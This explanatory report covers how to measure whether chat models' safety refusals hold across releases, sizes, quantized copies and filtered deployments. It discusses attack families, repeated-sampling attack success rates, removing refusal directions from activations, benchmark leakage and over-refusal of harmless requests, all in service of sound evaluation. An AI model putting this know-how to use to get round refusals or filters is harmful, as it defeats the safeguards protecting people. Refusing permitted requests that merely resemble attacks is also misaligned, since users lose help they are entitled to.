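# Measuring whether safety training holds across versions and variants of a chat model

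## What varies between versions of a chat model, and what a jailbreak test measures

A chat model is a large language model that a developer has trained to hold a conversation and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. Developers usually publish a family of these models, in several sizes and over a series of releases. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the billions of numbers that make it up), anyone can compress the model or train it further. A safety test usually covers one member of the family. Whether its result holds for the rest depends on what the members have in common and on what the test counted.

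### How a model comes to refuse

Training begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and fluent language, but no settled habit of answering questions or declining them.

Developers add those habits afterwards, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes this as two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, it trains on comparisons between a better answer and a worse one. The classic form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how people rank several answers to the same request, a separate reward model learns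 to predict their rankings, and the chat model then trains to score well with the reward model, usually under a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Large Language Models* (2026) covers both RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

Safety data can enter at either step. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training with Tülu 3, a public post-training recipe. The recipe mixes safety examples from three public collections with the ordinary examples for supervised fine-tuning, then applies DPO. It ends with two stages of reinforcement learning, which they left out because those stages add no safety data. A developer who runs such stages changes the weights again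 without showing the model more safety examples, so any change in refusal is a side effect.

Commercial developers repeat the training loop many times, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that they update the preference data, reward models and safety policies as they go. Two releases from one company may therefore have been trained to refuse different things.

### What the test counts

A jailbreak is a way of putting a harmful request so that a safety-trained model answers it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, distinguish a jailbreak test from a plain safety test. In the safety test the model gets the harmful request as it stands. In the jailbreak test it gets the same request after an attack has transformed it. The difference between the two is what they call the resilience gap:

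RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of answers that stay within the benchmark's safety standard. Across eight open-weight models, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one, a gap of about 7.6 points. The mean gap was about 21 points for the three models with 31 billion parameters or fewer, while three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

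A negative gap is not necessarily good news. Maple and colleagues list several possible causes, including that the model failed to interpret the transformed request, or that it reacted to the appearance of a jailbreak rather than to the harmful content. A model that reacts to appearance would also refuse a harmless question presented in the same way. So a low attack success rate (the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as a success) can come from a model that recognises harm or from one that recognises odd formatting. The rate also depends on the number of attempts per request and on the judge's standard.

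Attacks come in families. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, sort single-prompt attacks by how they work:

- Perturbation changes the surface of a request and keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse puts the request into an unusual representation.
- Overt carriers wrap it in an open pretence, typically role-play.
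- Composition and ordering spreads it over fragments or exploits their sequence.

Their scheme leaves out attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation and attacks that tamper with training. *Guarding the Guardrails* instead sorts attacks into seven families, including persuasion, impersonation and data poisoning. There is no agreed classification, so "resistant to jailbreaks" always means resistant to some selection of them.

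### How two models of one family can differ

The table runs roughly from the smallest change to the largest, except for the last row, which can be any size.

| Kind of variant | What the two share | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | All of the training | The precision of each weight |
| Second training run | Data, method and size | Random starting weights and the order of the data, and so every final weight |
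| Another size | Usually the developer, the method and much of the data | The number of weights, sometimes the training method too |
| Reasoning mode | All the weights, if one model offers both modes | Whether the model writes out reasoning before it answers |
| Distilled model | The student's starting checkpoint | Further training on a stronger model's answers |
| Fine-tuned model | The starting checkpoint | Further training on new data, often with no safety examples |
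| Next release | The name, and an unknown part of the data and method | Potentially everything, including the safety policy |
| Update under the same name | The name, often the weights | Filters, instructions or weights, sometimes without notice |

Compression is the most common variation on phones and laptops. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes the usual form, quantization to 4 bits. It rounds each weight to one of sixteen values, which shrinks the file to about a quarter of its original size. A third party often makes the compressed copy with a single command and checks only that it is still capable.

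Real comparisons seldom isolate one variable. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tests four successive releases of Google's open Gemma models, with 7, 9, 12 and 31 billion parameters, so model size changes with every release. The effect of reasoning is just as easy to confuse with that of another change. Some model families let users switch reasoning on or off with the same weights, but others offer a separate reasoning model with different weights. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tests 32 open models, which include both kinds.

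Names are also an unreliable way to identify models. Maple and colleagues had a rule against testing any model used to build their attacks. After the tests, they discovered that one subject, which a hosting company served as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, was an 8-bit copy of a checkpoint that had helped generate one of the attacks. They kept the result with a warning and plan to match models by checkpoint in future.

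### Why refusal might not survive the change

A compressed or lightly retrained model usually keeps most of its abilities, but two findings from 2024 make it less certain that it also keeps refusing harmful requests.

Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of safety-trained models with those of their base models at each position in a reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that safety training had changed the predictions mainly over the first few tokens. Later in the reply, the safety-trained model's predictions are similar to the base model's. Researchers call this shallow alignment. A reply that opens with a refusal continues to refuse, but if something pushes the opening tokens towards agreement, safety training has little effect on the rest.

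Lyu and colleagues explain why nearly all the learning in safety training happens on the opening words of a response. A base model given the start of a refusal will already continue it. Training corrects a model in proportion to its errors, so there is hardly anything left to correct at those later positions. In their analysis, if the base model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position (the signal the algorithm uses to adjust the weights) stays below a constant times √(2ε). The smaller ε is, the less the model learns there. The premise is idealised, because in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the probability of the expected next token climbs steeply after the first few positions but does not reach near-certainty. Lyu and colleagues present this measurement as support for a weaker version of the claim. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through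 The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a similar account, in which the training signal fades at later positions.

Shallowness comes from the usual training method rather than being a fixed property of language models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models keep an internal safety signal throughout a reply, and that this signal can be read at the special tokens that mark the assistant's turn. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but presents a design in which the model assesses the request before answering and the effect of training spreads across the whole assessment. Two releases could therefore refuse equally often but differ in how deep the refusal goes.

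The evidence so far suggests that reasoning models have the same problem, even though they write at length before answering. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open reasoning models at the first token of their reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would refuse a request with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). After roughly the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed.

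The other finding concerns activations, the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over many harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations. They found that removing this one direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests, and that adding it made models refuse harmless ones.

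Later work showed that "a single direction" was too simple, but a low-dimensional structure still seems a fair description of safety refusals. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a jailbreak can switch off the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B the directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. Yet pushing the model along any of them had nearly the same effect,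 increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction was more selective. Safety refusals collapsed, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests it had other reasons to decline, such as missing information.

Given these findings, it isn't safe to assume that refusal is spread through the whole network and must therefore degrade no faster than everything else. The findings don't prove that rounding the weights breaks refusal, since a narrow mechanism can still be robust.

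### The model and the system around it

Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them is testing the model itself, while someone who sends prompts to a company's service is testing a larger system that includes the model.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has several layers of defence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* lists trained refusals, classifiers (smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous content as they happen), and later analysis of patterns of misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, but sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A jailbreak test of Fable 5 on those subjects therefore partly tests the routing and Opus 4.8.

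When an attack fails against a system that combines a safety-trained model with filters, the failure alone doesn't show which layer stopped it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning none that worked on more than 75% of the requests in any of the weapons and cyber domains tested. This is a strong result for the system, but much weaker evidence about the model's safety training or how a copy of the model would behave without the filters.

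The layers around the model also change independently of the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company retrained the biology classifier after launch so that it would trigger on many fewer harmless requests. Such changes can be large; Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported an 85% cut in interventions on medical or biology questions. Test results from before and after such an update could differ even if the weights stayed the same.

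Even an ordinary system prompt, the instructions a company places ahead of a conversation, can greatly affect how often jailbreaks succeed. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven models against three attacks and changed only the system prompt, using personality descriptions unrelated to safety. One attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. Another's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to as little as 2%. Harmful requests made without an attack failed every time under every prompt, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the effect.

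### Three meanings of "reliable"

Suppose a developer claims that safety training is reliable across the variants of a model. This could mean that the attack success rate is low in every variant, that the rate is the same in every variant, or that the same attacks succeed on every variant.

These claims come apart easily. A rate that goes from 1% to 4% has stayed low and has also quadrupled. A rate that sits at 60% in both variants is perfectly stable and no comfort to anybody. And equal rates can conceal different weaknesses, as in this invented test of two models on ten requests, where × marks a successful attack:

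| Request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | × | × | × | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Model B | – | – | × | – | – | – | × | – | × | – |

Both models have an attack success rate of 30%, but their results differ on four of the ten requests, and only one of the three attacks that broke A also broke B. Two unrelated models with these rates would share 0.9 failures on average (0.3 × 0.3 × 10), so an overlap of one is about what chance would give. A team that fixed A's three failures and assumed this also fixed B's would miss two of them.

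Actual models can also have similar overall rates but differ in which prompts break them. In the Gemma study, the first two releases had overall rates of 21.3% and 19.0%, a difference well within chance, but their rates for cybercrime were 70.4% and 47.2%. Kaya found a milder version of this in 8-bit copies of three small models, where the overall rate of harmful replies barely moved but the verdict changed on 3% to 10% of individual prompts. Chang and colleagues found that how often a model broke depended strongly on its pretraining data, while which prompts broke it depended mostly on the particular pretraining run.

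Which meaning matters depends on the use. A company choosing a model to deploy wants the rate to be low. A regulator who has test results for the original but not the copy needs the rate to be the same, or at least no higher. Anyone who tests a new variant by replaying attacks that worked on an old one is relying on the third meaning, that the same attacks succeed on both, usually without saying so. This is the most demanding meaning, because it guarantees equal rates, while two models with equal rates can still fail on different attacks.

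## Stating what is being compared

Two attack success rates can support a claim that a model is "reliable", in any sense of the word, only if they measure the same thing. A tester can't tell whether they do from the percentages alone, and so needs to write down the quantity to be compared before running any tests.

Official guidance only partly covers how to state what is being compared. NIST, the US standards agency, announced draft guidance in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's first group of practices covers defining an evaluation's objectives, but it deals with automated benchmarks in general. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial testing of safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) cover jailbreak tests more fully in *Comparison requires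 valid measurement*, using a method borrowed from the social sciences.

### From a percentage to a claim

Suppose someone uses the same attack to send the same 200 harmful requests to two releases of a model. The attack succeeds on 80 requests (40%) with the older release and 50 (25%) with the newer one. The counts alone establish the descriptive claim that the attack succeeded less often on the newer release in this test. The inferential claim that it would also succeed less often on other requests of this kind requires that the 200 requests represent the wider population and that the gap be too large to be due to chance. The evaluative claim that the newer release is safer requires all of this and a reason to treat a lower rate as a sign of safety, since a release that refused every request, including harmless ones, would have a rate of 0%.

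Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people often draw evaluative conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. They give the example of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. No doctor would accept that comparison, however many patients took part. They say jailbreak studies commonly make comparisons of this sort.

Their remedy is to define a threat model with three parts:

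- The success criterion is a definition of the answers that count as undesirable.
- The distribution of requests is the population of harmful requests that the claim is about.
- The attack conditions are what the attacker knows, controls and can spend, including whether the attacker develops the attack on the model under test or replays one developed elsewhere.

Once the tester also decides how to combine several attempts at one request, these parts define the probability that the attack succeeds on a request drawn from that population. The measured rate is only an estimate of this probability. To obtain this estimate, the tester uses a judge in place of the success criterion and a finite list of prompts in place of the population, and either can be a poor substitute.

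Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing for the claim at hand. A two-year survival rate and a three-year survival rate, for example, do not meet this condition. Measurement validity means that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its underlying probability. This condition can fail if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's, or if the list of "harmful" requests includes ones that a model may reasonably answer.

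A definition needs to be relevant to safety as well as precise. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a tester could define an undesirable answer as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

Running an identical test on both models does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trained the newer release on the published test prompts, the test no longer measures the same thing on both releases. Sometimes a fair comparison even requires different procedures. For example, a test of toxic speech in Canada needs separate English and French prompts based on a single definition of toxic speech.

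The attack conditions are the easiest part of a comparison to leave vague, and they can change the result. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the networking company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested a group of closed models with single prompts and with conversations of several turns. The two tests ranked the models differently. The claim "model X resists jailbreaks better than model Y" is therefore incomplete without at least the number of turns.

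All this matters only when someone compares rates. One working jailbreak is enough to disprove a claim that none exists.

### One attempt or many

An attack success rate is usually the percentage of requests, not attempts, that succeed, so allowing more attempts per request can raise it. A one-shot rate allows one attempt per request, while a best-of-K rate counts a request as successful if any of K attempts succeeds.

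The link between them is short to derive. Suppose that each attempt at a given request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 98% after 392. The model and the attack are the same in all three cases.

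Attacks with adjustable settings give the tester still more rates to choose from. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 configurations of one encoding attack on Mistral-7B, using 100 requests. The average configuration succeeded on 15.9% of requests and the best one on 81%, while every request succeeded under at least one configuration. A tester could therefore report an attack success rate of 16%, 81% or 100% from the same data.

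### A published comparison, re-examined

In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies only the decoding settings, which control how software picks each token from the model's predictions. They reported a success rate of 0.89 against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for a string of text to add to the request. They concluded that their attack was more effective.

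Chouldechova and colleagues worked out what each figure counted. The rival attack spent 500 steps improving its added text, and the model then answered the final version once, so the attack's figure is a one-shot rate. Huang and colleagues' attack collected eight answers under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model chose the most promising answer and a judge ruled on that one, so the result is very nearly a best-of-392 rate. A fairer test would have given the rival 392 attempts too, using the intermediate versions of its added text. The published figures don't show which attack would have won that test.

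To find out how much the decoding settings themselves had contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 answers per request under each setting and computed both the one-shot and best-of-49 rates. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.) The best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. Higher temperature made success less likely on many prompts but raised others from practically no chance to a small one. These changes left the average almost the same, but a small chance per attempt can be enough to produce a success in 49 attempts. On the 7B model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings had some effect of their own.

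Chouldechova and colleagues also examined a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, which gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per request but gave the plain, unmodified requests only one. They sent the 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at temperature 2.0, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. In the original study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, there is little evidence that a sophisticated attack helps if it doesn't clearly beat repeating the plain request.

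Temperature 2.0 is far above ordinary use, and some of the 160 requests weren't really harmful, so 83% probably overstates the danger of repeating a request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar experiment at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, half the requests succeeded at least once according to the strictest of their three judges, and about 42% did according to an informal reading by hand. The effect is smaller than in the earlier experiment, but a test with one attempt per request would have missed it.

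Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates should not be taken as estimates for a current model. But the flaw in method they reveal would also spoil a comparison of two models released this month.

### When the order reverses

Giving both models the same number of attempts removes this mismatch, but the result can still depend on the number the tester chose. In a hypothetical example, version A of a model breaks with probability 0.05 on every prompt, and version B breaks with probability 0.6 on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest.

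| Attempts per prompt (K) | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% |

Version A looks slightly safer than version B with one attempt but far more dangerous with 50, and the order has already reversed by the second attempt. Any claim that A is safer than B therefore has to include the number of attempts, K.

The reversal occurs because the two versions spread their risk differently across the prompts. The best-of-K rate for a set of prompts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K, with a separate p for each prompt. This curve flattens as p grows, so extra attempts make more difference on a prompt with a small but real chance of breaking than on one already likely to break on the first attempt. For a given one-shot rate, the best-of-K rate is highest when every prompt carries the same risk.

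Results for real models depart from the equal-risk formula as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers prompt injection, a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. It reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every case had carried the same 4.7% risk, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The shortfall at a hundred attempts suggests that some cases were much harder to break than others, although attempts that resembled each other would have a similar effect.

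In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini as the number of attempts grew. One attack made random changes to the letters of a request, and the other used a trained model to generate text to add to it. The random changes did worse with one attempt but were ahead by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, they had broken 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the generated text. The same arithmetic applies when comparing two versions of a model under one attack.

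Nguyen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two attacks reversed, this time on the Vicuna model. A rewriting attack scored 64% and a fictional-scenario attack 32%, but when a different number of attempts was allowed, they scored 16% and 66%. This is weaker evidence about K because they had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one.

The best way to avoid depending on one value of K is to report the rate at several. This costs nothing extra if the tester has stored all the answers. Suppose there are M answers to a request and k of them count as successes. Then the chance that K answers picked at random include at least one success is:

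1 − C(M − k, K) / C(M, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 50 stored answers and two successes, ten attempts would include a success 36% of the time. The tester averages this probability over the requests and repeats the calculation for each K up to M.

The calculation means little if the answers are copies of each other. At temperature zero, a model gives essentially the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, so 50 attempts amount to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends checking for this by dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of attempts. The median ratio in its main experiments was 0.97 or higher.

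Extrapolating beyond the number of stored answers is riskier. The obvious method estimates p for each prompt from its own results and puts that into the formula. A prompt that survived 100 attempts then gets a p of exactly zero, so the method predicts that it will survive any number of attempts. Feng and colleagues tested this method on the random-changes attack on GPT-4.1-mini. Using 100 attempts per request, it predicted a rate of 77% at 1,000 attempts, but the true rate was 93%.

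Their alternative assumes that the values of p across prompts follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of prompts still unbroken shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) as the number of attempts N grows, where α comes from fitting the curve to the data. With α = 0.4, about 40% of the prompts unbroken after 100 attempts remain unbroken after 1,000. Over twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, this method cut the average error from 12.0 percentage points to 1.7. It could still mislead for a model like version B, because a beta distribution cannot represent a group of prompts that never break.

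The most relevant K depends on the attacker. A one-shot rate suits a question about people who ask once and give up. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can query the model for hours without anyone noticing, so even K = 50 may be too low.

Developers don't agree on what to publish. In 2026, VentureBeat compared safety documents for prompt injection. It found that Anthropic gave results for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, so a buyer can't compare these results directly.

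### The settings to fix or report

A comparison should record at least the dated model identifier, system prompt, temperature, length cap, reasoning budget, tools and provider filters. A change in any of them can look like a change in safety training.

The model identifier should point to one exact checkpoint, because product names are unreliable. Developers save many snapshots during training, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards alongside the final one. On a hosted service, a general name may switch to new weights during a test, so that the result is an average over two models. For downloaded weights, the record should include the exact file and its numerical precision. Runs may still differ even then. Chouldechova and colleagues occasionally got different answers with settings that should always have picked the most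 probable token.

The system prompt can improve safety while the weights stay the same. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai app's safety instructions than through the API (the interface for programmers) with no system prompt. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by updating the app's system prompt. Someone who tested the app before and after that update could easily have credited the improvement to retraining. Conversely, testing the old release in the app and the new one through the API could make the new one look worse than it is.

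Temperature affects best-of-K rates most, as the Llama 2 experiments showed. It also varies between models in studies that aren't meant to compare temperatures. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna at 0.8 but Qwen3 at 0.6, and partly for this reason they decline to explain the differences between the models. When releases have different default temperatures, it is defensible either to use one temperature for both, which helps to isolate the effect of the model, or to use each model's default, which compares what users actually get. The tester should choose between these comparisons in advance.

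The length cap limits how many tokens the model may produce. A low cap can cut an answer off before anything harmful appears. The cap can also distort the judging. HarmBench, which introduced a widely used set of harmful requests, reports that measured success rates fell as answers got longer. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge caused this drop, since adding text to a harmful answer doesn't normally make it harmless.

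The reasoning budget is the number of tokens a model may spend on reasoning before it answers. If reasoning counts towards the length cap, a model that reasons for too long may run out of tokens and return nothing, which a careless judge will count as safe. If two releases are tested with different budgets, a difference in their results may come from the budget as well as from the releases themselves.

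Tools such as web search change what there is to measure. A model that can search the web may return harmful details it never learned in training, or read a page that contains an attack. A rise in the attack success rate after a developer adds search therefore doesn't show that refusal training got weaker.

A provider's filters can keep a prompt from reaching the model being tested. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the result of a flagged request to Fable 5 depended on the route. Anthropic's own apps automatically sent the request to Opus 4.8 instead, and the company's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log. Through the API, the request was refused unless the tester had enabled a fallback. A jailbreak test could therefore score Opus 4.8's answer on one route and an automatic refusal on the other, and attribute both to Fable 5.

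With these details, an invented claim might read: "We tried the same role-play attack up to 20 times on each of 300 requests for help with fraud. At least one attempt succeeded on 31% of requests with the March checkpoint and 18% with the September checkpoint. Both tests used the API with the provider's filters active, no system prompt, no tools, temperature 1.0, reasoning off and a cap of 2,000 tokens, and the same judge scored every answer." Another team could check this claim, though it is much longer than "the new version is safer".

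## Choosing the harmful requests and the attacks

In the sample claim about fraud, the team reports using 300 requests and a role-play attack but doesn't explain why it chose them. With other requests, or with an attacker who could search for a new attack on each checkpoint, the improvement might have disappeared. A tester can compare the two versions in several ways, each of which measures something different. The tester can use published lists of requests, replay attacks that worked on an earlier version, search for new attacks on each version, or measure how much effort it takes to find an attack that works repeatedly.

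### Published sets of requests

Most studies start from a public list of harmful requests. Four well-known ones are HarmBench, StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and WildJailbreak.

*HarmBench* (2024) was designed to make the results of different attacks comparable, and its first release included tests of 18 automated attack methods on 33 models. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), HarmBench sorts requests by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by form (standard, contextual, copyright or multimodal). Some studies use only part of the set, so two "HarmBench scores" may come from different lists of requests. For example, *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026), which tests a safety training method, uses 200 standard requests.

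*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes the other three. StrongREJECT has 313 requests in six categories of misuse. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests in 44 finer categories, along with copies of the whole set reworded in slang, technical terms or a simple cipher. WildJailbreak has 262,000 synthetic safety examples, including 2,213 jailbreak prompts for testing. Testers add the attack themselves when they use a list of plain requests, but WildJailbreak's test prompts already contain one, so a score on them reflects the request and the attack together.

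These sets are not fully independent. JailbreakBench takes 45% of its 100 harmful requests from older collections, including HarmBench.

The most obvious danger with a public set is leakage, where the test prompts end up in a model's training data. This can happen through ordinary research. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) built its training data from HarmBench by wrapping each request in several jailbreaks and keeping the cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. This produced 830 to 1,330 examples. The paper measured jailbreak resistance on other sets, but anyone who later ran HarmBench on such a model would be testing it partly on prompts it was trained on.

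Leakage can also happen by accident. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) found 1,803 jailbreak responses in plain text in JailbreakBench's public files, including 940 marked as successful, with the harmful answers in full. If a developer's web crawler collected this material for pretraining, the effect on the result would be hard to predict. Training on the prompts followed by refusals might make a model refuse them more often, but training on them followed by harmful answers might make it refuse them less.

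One defence against leakage is secrecy. Maple and colleagues don't disclose which attacks their benchmark uses, although authorised auditors can examine the evidence. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, keeps its test items private for the same reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. But outsiders then can't check whether the requests are any good. Someone who has to use a public set can write new requests in the same categories and test both versions of the model on the published and new requests. If the newer version does better only on the published ones, leakage is a likely reason.

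Public sets also saturate, meaning nearly every model gets nearly the same score. If two releases each refuse 199 of 200 plain requests, there is almost no room to measure an improvement. The same set can still reveal a decline, such as when a compressed copy starts answering requests the original refused.

Newer projects use different material. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own. None of the five is among the four older sets described here. The index also scores answers to harmless requests on the same subjects, so a model can't get the top score by refusing everything.

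### Requests that are not harmful

A list of "harmful" requests may contain questions that a model ought to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests, ten for each of 16 categories of prohibited use, that Chu and colleagues had published for their comparison of jailbreak methods. They became suspicious because models often answered the requests without any attack. The rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and in some categories it reached 80% to 94%. The adult-content category included questions about using dating apps and about how subscription sites work.

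The political category was little better. Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy explicitly prohibited political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the category's ten requests with the policy and found that one was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

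Requests like these can reverse a comparison of two versions. Suppose the older release refuses all ten political requests, and the newer one answers the two allowed ones because its developer has reduced over-refusal. The measured attack success rate rises from 0% to 20%, although the newer release is no less safe and is more useful.

To screen out unsuitable requests, Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI had two experts rate each of 180 technical requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The experts judged whether the request made scientific sense, whether the harm went beyond that of ordinary dual-use information, and whether someone could get the same content with innocent wording. The last test removes requests whose only harmful part is the stated purpose, since an attacker can leave the purpose out. The experts partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where industry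 and teaching use much of the same knowledge.

Good requests can still differ in difficulty. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates difficulty across categories, so the requests in one category may be much harder than those in another. We can reasonably say that a new release improved on the fraud requests, because both releases got the same ones, but we have much less reason to say that the release does worse on fraud than on hate speech.

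### Replaying known attacks

A replayed attack is developed on one model and tried unchanged on another. Replaying an attack is the natural way to find out whether a developer has fixed a known vulnerability. Companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), so a new release will often resist old attacks.

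However, the fix may cover only the attack's original wording. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to have lost much of their effect, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they built a new version of each attack using the same method. A tester comparing two releases can run both the original attack and a new version. If the original now fails but the new version still works, the developer has probably blocked the original wording without fixing the underlying weakness. It also helps to apply the same attack to some harmless requests, to check whether the new release rejects anything that looks like a jailbreak.

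Replay has a less obvious bias in favour of whichever version the attacks did not come from. In the earlier example with ten requests, models A and B each failed on three, with one failure in common. A tester who replayed A's three failures on B would see one succeed, and might report that the attack success rate had fallen from 100% to 33%. Replaying B's three failures on A would produce the same fall, although neither model is safer than the other. Testers can correct for this by replaying attacks in both directions and rerunning each attack on the model it came from, since some of the original successes will have been due to chance.

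### When an attack carries over

Researchers have studied whether an attack replayed on a second model should be expected to work. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to the 313 StrongREJECT requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

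A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. An attack's strength on the source model was its average score over the ten answers. It succeeded on the target model if at least one of the ten answers scored 0.5 or higher.

They also measured how similarly two models represent text. They gave both models 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded each model's internal state at the end of each one. For every instruction they then found the 100 others with the closest internal states in that model, and linked them to it. The similarity of the two models is

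similarity = (links present in both models) / (links present in either model)

Two models score highly if they tend to group the same instructions together. Because the instructions were harmless, the score should depend little on how either model refuses.

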